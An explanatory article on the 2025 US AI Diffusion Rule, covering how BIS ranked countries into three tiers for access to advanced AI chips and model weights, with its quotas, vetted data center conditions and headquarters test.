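# How the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule ranked countries by trust

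## US chip export controls before the ranking

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US regulation of January 2025 that set who outside the United States could buy advanced AI chips and who could hold copies of the most capable proprietary AI models. It sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers and officials came to call Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3. Buyers in the eighteen partner countries of Tier 1 could get chips almost freely. Buyers in Tier 2 faced quotas unless the US government had vetted their data centers. Tier 3 covered countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the Chinese territory of Macau, and buyers there remained barred. A buyer's treatment also depended on where its parent company was based, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Japan was treated as a Tier 3 buyer.

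The rule, formally called the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian goods with possible military uses. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed most of it from the law. The quotas and the control on AI models were new, but most of the rest drew on controls BIS had been building since 2022, first against China and then more widely.

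### Licenses, exceptions and presumptions

Congress gave the president power over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and told him to use it mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, decides which exports of them need a license, and investigates violations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, briefly outlines the system in its legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

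An export license permits a particular transaction, covering specific goods, their quantity, and the buyer. A license can also be required after the goods leave the United States, either to reexport them from one foreign country to another or to transfer them between two parties within the same foreign country. A license exception lets exporters ship without applying for a license if they meet its conditions, such as a limit on quantity or a written promise from the buyer.

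When an exporter does have to apply for a license, BIS has usually published how officials will review the application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them an unusually good reason to approve it. Case-by-case review lies between the two. A presumption of denial still allows approval in principle, but Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide to the AI Diffusion Rule, describes the treatment of the lowest tier as an "effective embargo". BIS can also change the presumption without changing the license requirement. For example, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

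The controls would have limited reach if they covered only goods exported from the United States, because Nvidia, the California company whose processors dominate AI, relies on factories in Taiwan for its advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to foreign-made items. An item is covered if its maker used specified American software or technology to produce it, or produced it in a plant whose major equipment is itself the product of such technology. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes that most advanced chips still depend on American software or technology at some stage, so the rule covers nearly all of them. The firm also says that BIS's claims of this kind have arguably gone far beyond its ability to enforce them abroad.

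### Why the controls aim at chips

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. Its developers first design the arrangement of the operations, but the output is close to meaningless until they train the model. During training, they feed it large quantities of data while an algorithm gradually adjusts the model weights, the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts. BIS explained in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the weights are the valuable part because rivals can often look up or work out a model's design, but producing new weights takes a new training run. Anyone who copies the weights can also send them across the world instantly. Weights are "closed" when the developer has not published them.

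Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes so much arithmetic that developers have to spread the work over thousands of chips. The AI Diffusion Rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. One Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that went on sale in 2022, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so it would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold alone. Ten thousand H100s would need about four months, and longer in practice, because no cluster runs at its theoretical peak. A laboratory with a hundred H100s can do useful work, but it cannot train a rival to the best models in a reasonable time. Large clusters are also physical equipment in known buildings, which gives an export-control office something concrete to regulate.

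To write limits on computing power, BIS needed a unit, and since October 2023 it has used total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip the sum is simple:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length in bits of the numbers in each operation

The official definition counts multiply-and-add steps, so the legal formula includes a factor of 2 because each step is two operations. Counting each multiply and each add separately, an H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 is roughly 15,800. The product is the same for 8-bit numbers because the chip processes them twice as fast.

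The control list entry for advanced chips, 3A090.a, covers chips with at least 4,800 TPP, less than a third of an H100's. It also covers chips with at least 1,600 TPP if they have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimeter, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by combining smaller chips. Another entry, 4A090.a, covers servers that contain these chips. TPP is a crude measure because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both matter in training. BIS put separate controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. But TPP can be added across chips, and a quota for a country requires such a total. Ten thousand H100s, for example, come to 158 million TPP.

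### From one country to the whole world

For years BIS restricted exports for Chinese supercomputing one buyer at a time, through the Entity List, its register of foreign organizations that need special permission to receive US goods. In 2015 it listed China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors in two supercomputers that US officials believed were used for nuclear weapons work. From October 2022, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to anyone in China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. Three license exceptions remained, mainly for repairs, for software updates to equipment lawfully in China, and for shipments to the US government's own agencies. BIS wanted to keep the chips from being used for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance.

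In the same document, while explaining a companion restriction on help with chipmaking, BIS gave a reason for no longer relying on what a seller knows about a buyer. It argued that China's policy of fusing its military and civilian industries makes it harder to tell which goods will end up in a forbidden use. The argument also applies to the chips themselves, and a version of it underlies the later ranking, since officials judge the country when they doubt they can sort its buyers. But a company's origin could already count in its favor in 2022, when BIS promised case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment going to plants in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries.

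A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) extended the controls to many more countries, including the Gulf monarchies. US export law already sorted countries into lettered groups, and BIS now required licenses for exports to three of them: D:1 (national-security concern), D:4 (missile-technology concern), and D:5 (arms embargo). It exempted countries that were also in the favored groups A:5 or A:6.

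The other change was the headquarters test. Exporters now needed a license to supply any company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the chips were going to a data center in an allied state. BIS worried that Chinese cloud companies would set up servers abroad and let firms in China train their models on them.

The 2023 provisions already amounted to a ranking with three grades. Macau, the D:5 countries and their companies faced a presumption of denial. Other buyers in D:1 and D:4 countries needed a license but had a presumption of approval. Buyers elsewhere, including Germany, Brazil and Malaysia, needed no license unless their parent company was based in Macau or a D:5 country or another restriction applied.

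The controls still did not cover remote access to chips. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could not freely buy advanced chips for a data center in Malaysia, but it could rent time on chips owned by someone else.

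In October 2024 BIS began assessing individual data centers as well as countries. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2024), a data center company in a country subject to the license requirement could apply for validated end user (VEU) status, which let it receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. D:5 countries could not take part. An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, describe its dealings with organizations on US blacklists, submit its plans for physical security and cybersecurity, and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Its government also had to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would stay safe and secure.

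Earlier controls rested on a judgment, which BIS restated in the AI Diffusion Rule, that the military and intelligence services of hostile countries could do harm with even small quantities of advanced chips. In January 2025, BIS also addressed the effect of large quantities in all other countries. Exporters would need a license to send advanced chips, or the closed weights of the most advanced models, to any destination, with exceptions for favored countries, small orders and vetted companies. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule for chips to every destination.

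BIS's main worry was diversion, in which controlled goods reach a buyer, country or use that the exporter was not allowed to supply. It cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It also said some risk of theft or diversion remains even when the buyer is a vetted firm in an allied country with strong export controls.

BIS called the new controls a "logical extension" of the old ones. Legally, that is fair, since the license requirement, the headquarters test and the VEU program were already in place. But the old controls were meant to keep small quantities of chips from an adversary, so officials had to know who the adversary was and who might be buying on its behalf. Now they also had to ration large quantities among everyone else, deciding how much computing power countries like Poland or India could have, and on what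 terms, when neither was accused of anything. BIS wanted these countries to buy American chips and to build any model short of the frontier, but it wanted the largest clusters only where it thought the risk of diversion or misuse was low. It therefore had to distinguish between friendly governments, which the China controls had never required, and it did so with two broad criteria and a list of names.

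### The rule on the books

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Days before that date, the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, issued a press release with the word "rescission" in its title. The department had told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule but had not repealed it, and the text remained in the regulations for 18 more months. When GAO inquired, Commerce said it had only begun rescinding the rule. GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect even though Commerce was treating it as rescinded.

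The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test from one section of the regulations to another. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule but left its text in place, it began to get questions about whether the test still applied, as Holland & Knight (2026) report. BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the test remained in full force for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they were located.

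The legal end came in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule mostly about rented computing power. A few pieces outlived it: Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept one license exception, for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. The main dates are these:

- 13 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which takes legal effect the same day.
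- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes it in the Federal Register.
- 12–13 May 2025: The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- 15 May 2025: The main compliance date passes without enforcement.
- 19 November 2026: BIS formally removes most of the rule from the regulations.

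## How the rule decided which countries to trust

In the rule's preamble, BIS called the Tier 1 countries low-risk destinations and gave two criteria for choosing them: the government had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies, and the country had "an ecosystem that will enable and encourage firms" to use advanced AI for the security and foreign policy interests that the United States shares with its allies and partners.

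The criteria cover different kinds of trust. The diversion criterion concerns a country's ability to control chips, which depends on laws against passing them on, customs officers who can recognize a suspicious shipment, and prosecutors willing to bring a case. The ecosystem criterion concerns political alignment, or whether the US government can expect a country's companies to use powerful AI for purposes it supports. A country can do well on one and badly on the other. Switzerland belongs to the main international agreements on export control but to no military alliance. Estonia is a NATO member and firmly supports US security policy, but that does not show how well its customs service would catch a diverted server.

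BIS defined neither criterion. It did not list the measures a government needed or ask for evidence that they worked, and "ecosystem" could mean a country's AI companies or simply its foreign policy. Six pages later, when BIS justified the exception for model weights, it worded the test differently. Governments now needed measures taken "with a view to" preventing diversion, which describes an aim more than a result. The ecosystem had to encourage uses with "significant economic benefits", and BIS no longer mentioned shared security interests. Israel, Singapore and Switzerland would seem to pass that version easily, yet BIS used the same list of countries, which left them out.

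This may only be hasty drafting, since the second version is also missing a word. A White House fact sheet issued with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is closer to the first, describing the partners as having "robust technology protection regimes" and technology ecosystems aligned with US security and foreign policy interests. Still, the list of partners is the same under both versions, so the criteria probably did not produce it and read more like a description of a list that officials had already agreed on.

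### Eighteen names, an embargo list and a remainder

BIS drew up a new list for only one of the three groups. The eighteen partners in Tier 1 were:

- **Europe:** the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Spain and Italy
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan
- **North America:** Canada

The list in the regulations, headed "Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries", has nineteen names because it includes the United States. BIS did not use the word "tier" in its explanation of the rule or in the provisions that sorted countries, where it referred to the groups by paragraph number. Commentators used the word from the start. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a think tank commentary published the day the rule was released,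 divides the world into tiers one, two and three.

For Tier 3, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used Country Group D:5, its copy of the State Department's arms-embargo list. If the two versions differ, the State Department's prevails. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the bureau's official table of country groups, listed 23 countries in D:5 in November 2024. They included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti, Zimbabwe and the Central African Republic, whose embargoes have nothing to do with computing. BIS also added Macau to Tier 3.

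Because the rule borrowed the list, a country could change tiers without anyone making a decision about AI. Cyprus, an EU member, was in D:5 until the State Department suspended its embargo status for a year starting in October 2023. BIS recorded the change in *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024). Cyprus was still off the list in November 2024, so it started in Tier 2. If the State Department had let the suspension lapse, Cyprus would have dropped into the same tier as China.

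Tier 2 covered all the other countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen.

BIS defined Tier 2 as every country outside the other two tiers, so it never had to count them, and published totals differ. International Intrigue's *The new rules that could upend AI* gives about 150 countries. Capital Brief's *US unveils new grip on AI chip exports, igniting criticism* attributes a figure of "over 120" to US officials, and The Decoder's *Biden splits the world into three groups* gives around 120.

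The higher figure is right for the whole tier. Of the 193 United Nations members, 152 remain after subtracting the United States, the 17 partners with UN seats (Taiwan has none) and the 23 embargoed countries. The lower figure, "over 120", probably counts only newly restricted countries. Of the 152, 22 had needed a license for advanced chips since 2023, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Excluding those 22 leaves 130.

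### How the list compares with older ones

BIS already had a list of trusted partners, Country Group A:5, whose 37 countries get easier treatment for many sensitive exports. Of the 18 Tier 1 partners, 17 are on that list, but BIS placed the other 20 countries on it in Tier 2, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India. The remaining Tier 1 partner, Taiwan, is in A:6, a less favored group that also includes Israel and Singapore. Taiwan also appears in one column of Country Group D, which lists countries that raise some concern.

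BIS kept the older country groups, and the AI Diffusion Rule itself used them for weaker chips. For processors in entry 3A090.b, just below the advanced class, the 2023 exemption still applied to countries in A:5 or A:6. Israel therefore qualified for the exemption on these chips, even though the rule limited how many of the more advanced chips it could receive.

Another BIS list, for encryption products, gives favorable treatment to 36 countries, including every member of the European Union. For AI chips, BIS put only some EU members in Tier 1. The table compares Tier 1 with five groups of countries that officials could have used instead. It excludes the United States from Tier 1 and from all five groups.

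| Group | Members | Tier 1 partners in it | Tier 2 countries in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 | 10 | 17 |
| NATO | 31 | 12 | 19 |
| BIS encryption list | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Country Group A:5 | 37 | 17 | 20 |
| All four export-control regimes | 29 | 17 | 12 |

Including the United States, 13 of NATO's 32 members were in Tier 1 and the other 19 were in Tier 2. The Carnegie Endowment's figure of "almost two dozen" NATO states in Tier 2 is a little high.

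Within the EU, a country's tier closely tracked when it joined. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (Wójtowicz and Zaręba, 2025), a briefing from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, notes that all the members admitted since 2004 were in Tier 2. These 13 countries are mostly former communist states. Ten of the 14 older members were in Tier 1, the exceptions being Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal.

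Skill at controlling exports could justify this division only if enforcement differed greatly between EU members. All 27 apply the same EU regulation on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, but each enforces it with its own officials, so standards may well vary. BIS published no comparison of those standards, and Wójtowicz and Zaręba call the basis for Tier 1 unclear.

### Which simple rule fits best

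Membership of the export-control regimes comes closest to explaining which countries the rule trusted. These are four voluntary agreements through which governments coordinate their controls: the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological materials, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seventeen of the 18 partners belonged to all four. Taiwan belonged to none, since most governments do not recognize it as a state. Another twelve countries, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Turkey, also belonged to all four but were left out of Tier 1. Full membership therefore seems to have been close to a requirement for Tier 1, but it was not enough. India lacked full membership because it was in the Wassenaar Arrangement, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 743*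 shows, but not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Alliance with the United States explains the choice of partners less well. Twelve of the 18 partners are in NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea have defense treaties with the United States. Alliance doesn't account for Ireland, New Zealand or Taiwan, and it doesn't explain why BIS put 19 other NATO members in Tier 2.

Taiwan's role in the chip supply chain could explain its place in Tier 1, since Nvidia has its advanced chips made there. The same explanation could also apply to Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which CSIS counts as semiconductor heavyweights. But it hardly explains why Norway and New Zealand were in Tier 1, or why Malaysia and Singapore, which both have substantial chip industries, were in Tier 2. BIS also did not need to put a country in Tier 1 to keep its factories running, because a separate license exception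 let private companies outside Tier 3 receive advanced chips for development, production or storage, provided their parent company was not from Tier 3 either.

Existing data center capacity also explains little about which countries BIS trusted. CSIS cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that Tier 1 countries hold more than 75 percent of the world's AI data center capacity. But the United States alone holds more than half of the world total, so the figure is weak evidence of how BIS chose the other eighteen. Malaysia, which was outside the trusted group, is the clearest counterexample. SemiAnalysis expected its capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and expected it to rank third in the world by 2026, behind the United States and China. BIS wanted to influence where companies built large clusters, so it had reason to control fast-growing sites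 outside the trusted group.

A combination of criteria fits the Tier 1 list better than any single criterion. CSIS and the Carnegie Endowment both describe Tier 1 as a mix of close Western allies, countries important to the chip industry, and the members of Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A more exact version combines the EU members that joined before 2004, the Five Eyes, and the Asian chip producers Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. This includes every Tier 1 partner except Norway and wrongly adds only Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. But anyone can match a list of 18 countries by combining enough groups, and this combination does not explain why the rule left those four out.

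CSIS suggests that BIS applied a second, unofficial filter, favoring countries whose reexport controls and enforcement mirrored those of the United States. On this view, even reliable allies could fall short if they lacked capacity or seemed likely routes for diversion. This is plausible and matches the diversion criterion. It would also explain how a country could belong to every regime and still miss Tier 1, since joining a regime is easier than policing exports. But it remains an inference, and testing it would require knowing how officials rated enforcement in, say, Spain compared with Portugal.

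Explanations based on alignment have exceptions. CSIS attributes Switzerland's placement in Tier 2 to its neutrality and India's to its history of nonalignment, but Ireland is militarily neutral and was in Tier 1. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the eighteen Tier 1 countries as allies that have explicitly sided with Washington in their policies toward China. Lithuania also did so, and suffered Chinese trade retaliation after letting Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, but it was in Tier 2. Spain was in Tier 1, although its prime minister had urged the EU in September 2024 to reconsider its tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

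Almost no country on the list has weak formal controls or distant relations with Washington, but many countries with neither problem are missing from it. The published criteria can explain most of the inclusions but not the exclusions, which are what need justifying in a ranking.

### The headquarters test

A country's rank also applied to its companies abroad. The 2023 test had singled out companies from Macau and embargoed countries. BIS now reversed that test for near-free access to advanced chips, requiring the buyer to be located in a Tier 1 country and both the buyer and its ultimate parent to be headquartered in one. A parent company from outside Tier 1 was now enough for an exporter to treat a buyer differently, even without a link to an adversary.

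A German-owned data center in Frankfurt could receive advanced chips under a license exception after certifying that it would not pass them on or rent them out for certain purposes. A data center in the same city owned by a company based in Warsaw could not use that exception, because its parent was in a Tier 2 country. For a large order, its supplier would need a license unless BIS had vetted the Polish company.

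It is hard to say how BIS would have reviewed the application, because two clauses of its licensing policy fit the case. One gives a presumption of approval to exports going to a Tier 1 country, and Frankfurt is in Germany, which is in Tier 1. The next applies the country quotas to exports to any company whose ultimate parent is outside Tier 1, and this company's parent is in Warsaw. Neither clause takes priority. If a quota did apply, it is unclear which country's it would be, because BIS planned to count chips against the country they were licensed to, and Germany had no quota.

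The opposite case, a German company with a data center in Warsaw, shows how much the parent's location mattered. The company could not use the chip exception either, since the site was in Poland. But it could apply for "universal" vetted status, which covered data centers in most of the world, whereas a Polish company could apply only for approval country by country. The parent's location mattered even more for closed model weights. The German company could keep controlled weights in Warsaw without a license if the data center met BIS's security standards. The Polish company would need a license to hold the same weights in Frankfurt, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

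The test also had effects inside the United States. BIS warned American cloud companies to be careful when they trained a frontier model for the US subsidiary of a company from outside Tier 1. If the subsidiary sent the finished weights home, the cloud company could be liable for helping it break the law. US law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, but BIS waived the new license requirement for model weights for permanent employees of companies based in Tier 1. An Indian engineer on the permanent staff of an American laboratory therefore did not need a license under that requirement, although an Indian company did.

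The headquarters test has a practical justification. Without it, a company could escape its country's quota by building across the nearest border, and a foreign parent may find it easier to move or misuse chips that it owns. But the test also applied a judgment about governments to companies those governments may not control. The Frankfurt data center would operate under German law and German inspectors, and Germany had already met the criterion on what a government does to prevent diversion. The remaining doubt was about the owner, and BIS resolved it by looking at where the owner had its head office.

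### No published way into Tier 1

BIS published no scores or reasons for individual countries. It said that it and other agencies had "identified" the destinations that met its criteria, after a year of consultation with the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. Governments had no detailed list of conditions to check themselves against, as companies did for vetted data centers. The data center conditions prohibited windows in the core server areas and required either roving guards or an intruder alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

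BIS also did not set out a procedure for moving a country to a higher tier. It said it would add a country to paragraph (b) of the list of partners once the US government had judged the security assurances from that country's government adequate, but being listed there only raised a country's quota. It made no such statement about paragraph (a), which was Tier 1. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), as it stood in late July 2025, still listed no countries under (b). BIS also promised to review the size of the quotas each year with other departments, but it did not promise to review the countries' ranks.

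BIS could still have promoted a country by amending the regulation. It invited public comments until 15 May 2025, though it had issued the rule without seeking them beforehand, as export control law allows. A Tier 2 government that wanted to move up therefore had to lobby without knowing what had counted against it. Dariusz Standerski, a Polish official, said the Biden administration had been unable to give a specific reason for Poland's rank, according to a news report carried by Froggyweb. *Trump Should Support European AI Allies*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, urged the new administration to work out with Poland and the Baltic states the security baselines they had to meet to reach Tier 1.

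BIS could have published a general standard while keeping its assessments of individual countries confidential. Officials may have had reasons for saying nothing, since some of their evidence was probably secret and publishing a grade for an ally's customs service would have caused a quarrel. But BIS itself quoted Congress's instruction that export rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and without a general standard, a government in Tier 2 could not tell whether to hire more customs inspectors or change its policy toward China.

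## What each tier could receive: chips, vetted data centers and model weights

How much a Tier 2 ranking hurt a country depended on what its companies could still buy. Exemptions from the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips were broad for Tier 1, narrower for Tier 2 and nearly absent for Tier 3. BIS treated closed model weights separately and more strictly. It never enforced the rule, so the limits described below were only planned, but the arguments for and against the ranking depend on how strict they were.

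### Tier 1 and Tier 3

BIS changed least at the two ends of the ranking. A buyer in a Tier 1 country whose parent was also from Tier 1 could receive any number of advanced chips under a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The owner of the chips first had to sign a certificate for the supplier. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text in a database of AI laws, gives the wording. Unless BIS agreed otherwise, the owner promised three things:

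- It would not rent out the chips for training a controlled frontier model to any company located or headquartered outside Tier 1, or with its ultimate parent outside Tier 1.
- It would not pass the chips to any use or user that US export law prohibits, such as a weapons program or a blacklisted company.
- It would not pass the chips to any company located or headquartered outside Tier 1, or with its ultimate parent there.

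The owner signed the certificate once, and it covered later shipments too. The supplier had to send it to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

The rule did not limit how many chips the eighteen partners could buy, and the White House said that "no restrictions" applied to these sales. But the promises restricted what buyers could do with the chips afterward. A Dutch cloud company could buy 100,000 chips without a license and rent some of them to a Brazilian bank for everyday work or for training a small model. Without some other authorization, the company could not sell those chips to the bank, even after two years, or move them to a data center it owned in Brazil.

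In Tier 3, BIS kept its presumption of denial. A Chinese buyer had no quota and no small-order allowance, and it could not apply for vetted status. BIS kept one exception, for weaker chips and for powerful ones not designed or marketed for data centers, such as some gaming cards. The supplier had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping. Officials would then check the buyer's links to military and intelligence organizations and ask whether it planned to combine the chips into a cluster. BIS gave the rest of the world a similar exception with no notice period, so the quotas in Tier 2 applied mainly to powerful data-center chips.

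### Small orders and country allocations

The easiest route in Tier 2 was a license exception for small orders. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS counted shipments from all suppliers together and treated the ultimate parent as the buyer, so a conglomerate could not increase its allowance through subsidiaries. The supplier had to ship to the buyer without a distributor and collect a signed statement that the buyer was still within the limit. It also had to tell BIS beforehand about any shipment of roughly 200 H100s or more.

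According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough for this exception, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations. The exception loosened the rules for Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, which had needed a license for advanced chips since 2023, but its size limit was a new restriction for Poland and Brazil, which had not needed one.

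BIS described the small-order limit as well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. That is right for a single year's purchase. Even at their theoretical peak speed, 1,700 H100s would need almost two years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for the control on model weights. But the allowance renewed every January, so a buyer that used all of it in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would own about 5,100 H100s, which could perform that many operations in under eight months. BIS probably expected the computing power needed for the most advanced models to grow faster than such a buyer could add chips.

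A larger order needed a license and counted toward the country's allocation. That allocation was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027 combined. BIS would presume approval until it had licensed that much to a country, then refuse further orders. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country were subtracted from the total. Because the allocation was measured in TPP, more powerful chips used it up faster. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the allocation would cover only about 22,000 of them.

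To stop companies from reserving quota they did not need, BIS required each application to include a purchase order for the actual quantity and generally limited licenses to one year instead of the usual four. It also planned to publish running totals. But it did not divide a country's allocation among buyers, so one early buyer could in principle take all of it. BIS also did not adjust the allocation for a country's size, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as Malta, with little more than half a million.

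A government could as much as double its country's allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving assurances to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) briefly described these as a commitment to protect advanced chips in a way consistent with US national security interests. The White House described a broader commitment to align export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. BIS did not mention clean energy, and it published no model agreement, so a government would have learned the terms only by negotiating.

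The State and Commerce Departments would lead those talks, but a company that wanted more chips than its country's allocation allowed could prompt them. Its supplier's license application could name the foreign officials for the U.S. government to contact. The list of countries with assurances was empty in late July 2025, so no government had received the increase by then.

### Vetted data centers

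A company could avoid depending on its country's allocation by asking BIS to vet its data centers. BIS split the validated end user (VEU) program of October 2024 into two kinds of status. Companies from Tier 1 could apply for universal status, which covered sites anywhere outside Tier 3. Companies from Tier 2 could apply only for national status, which covered one country at a time. The company that owned the chips had to apply, and if a different company operated them, the operator needed an authorization too.

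BIS, which would review the applications with other agencies, made the universal route easier. It aimed to decide complete universal applications within 30 days and promised to add no conditions beyond the published ones. For national applications, it set no such deadline and reserved the right to add requirements depending on the location. Only national applicants had to submit a list of current and potential customers. They also had to explain how they would verify that the chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals sent to secure servers nearby.

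The text was inconsistent on whether a company's government also had to take part. One provision, in AGORA's copy, allowed the United States to seek assurances from the government before granting national status. Another made Tier 2 companies eligible for that status only if their government had an arrangement with the United States, and it allowed BIS to revoke the status if either side withdrew.

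Both kinds of company had to meet the conditions in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations, several of which concerned their connections. They could have no ties, including joint research, to the foreign military and intelligence bodies that US export law restricts. They had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment made by Tier 3 companies. They also had to follow the US rules on investment in sensitive foreign technology, even if they were not American. BIS would examine their owners for Chinese or other Tier 3 influence.

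The buildings and networks had to meet a version of FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The company needed ways to detect hardware tampering and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. It could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a Tier 3 country, and it had to look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company from such a country. BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet the main conditions on physical security, cybersecurity and staff.

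A vetted company also had to report twice a year how many advanced chips it had at each facility, keep its records for five years and cooperate with inspections. If it broke the conditions, BIS could revoke its status in one country or everywhere.

A vetted company still needed BIS's permission to train a controlled frontier model in a Tier 2 country, or to rent out chips for that purpose to a customer headquartered outside Tier 1. It could fine-tune such a model (train it further for a particular task) without permission if this took no more than 25 percent as many operations as the original training. An Indian company with national status, for example, could own a very large cluster in India but would need permission to train a frontier model on it.

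BIS let each national VEU hold up to 633 million TPP per country in the first quarter of 2025, or about 40,000 H100s. The limit rose by about 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and then by about 50,000 a quarter, reaching 5.064 billion TPP, or about 320,000 H100s, in 2027. BIS said these figures were about twelve months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Moving the schedule back a year implies that BIS expected those clusters to need about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 320,000 in early 2026. The first figure matches the cluster of 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's xAI announced in September 2024.

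BIS allowed a universal VEU to place no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. The total included chips that its parents and subsidiaries owned. A US company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. A German or Japanese company had no home-country minimum and could spread its chips across Tier 1 as it liked.

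Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export regulations for telling companies where to locate their computing power, and compared it to the government's efforts to bring chip manufacturing to the United States. Export controls normally keep goods from certain buyers, but these percentages also kept computing power near home. The White House gave "keeping frontier training at home" as one of the aims.

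A Tier 1 company without universal status could still apply for ordinary licenses in Tier 2, but the licensing policy was as unclear for it as for the Polish company in Frankfurt. If the presumption of approval for Tier 1 companies overrode the country quota, an American cloud company could have built data centers in Poland without using any of Poland's quota or being vetted.

The main routes for data-center chips into a Tier 2 country were these:

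| Route | Limit | In H100s | Counted toward the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| License for an unvetted Tier 2 buyer | 790 million TPP per country through 2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| The same, with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | 100,000 | Yes |
| National VEU | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
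| Universal VEU | 7 percent of the company's total in one Tier 2 country, 25 percent in all of them | Depends on the company | No |

### Two companies, counted in H100s

Suppose a US cloud company owns one million H100s and has universal status. It must keep at least 500,000 of them at home. It may put up to 250,000 in Tier 2, with at most 70,000 in any one country, so it needs at least four Tier 2 countries to use its full share. The remaining 250,000 can go to the eighteen partners. If it has reached the limit in India, it must add 100,000 chips to its worldwide total before it can add 7,000 there.

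The percentage limits suited very large companies. A French company with 20,000 H100s and universal status could put only 1,400 of them in any one Tier 2 country, fewer than an unvetted local buyer could import in a year without a license.

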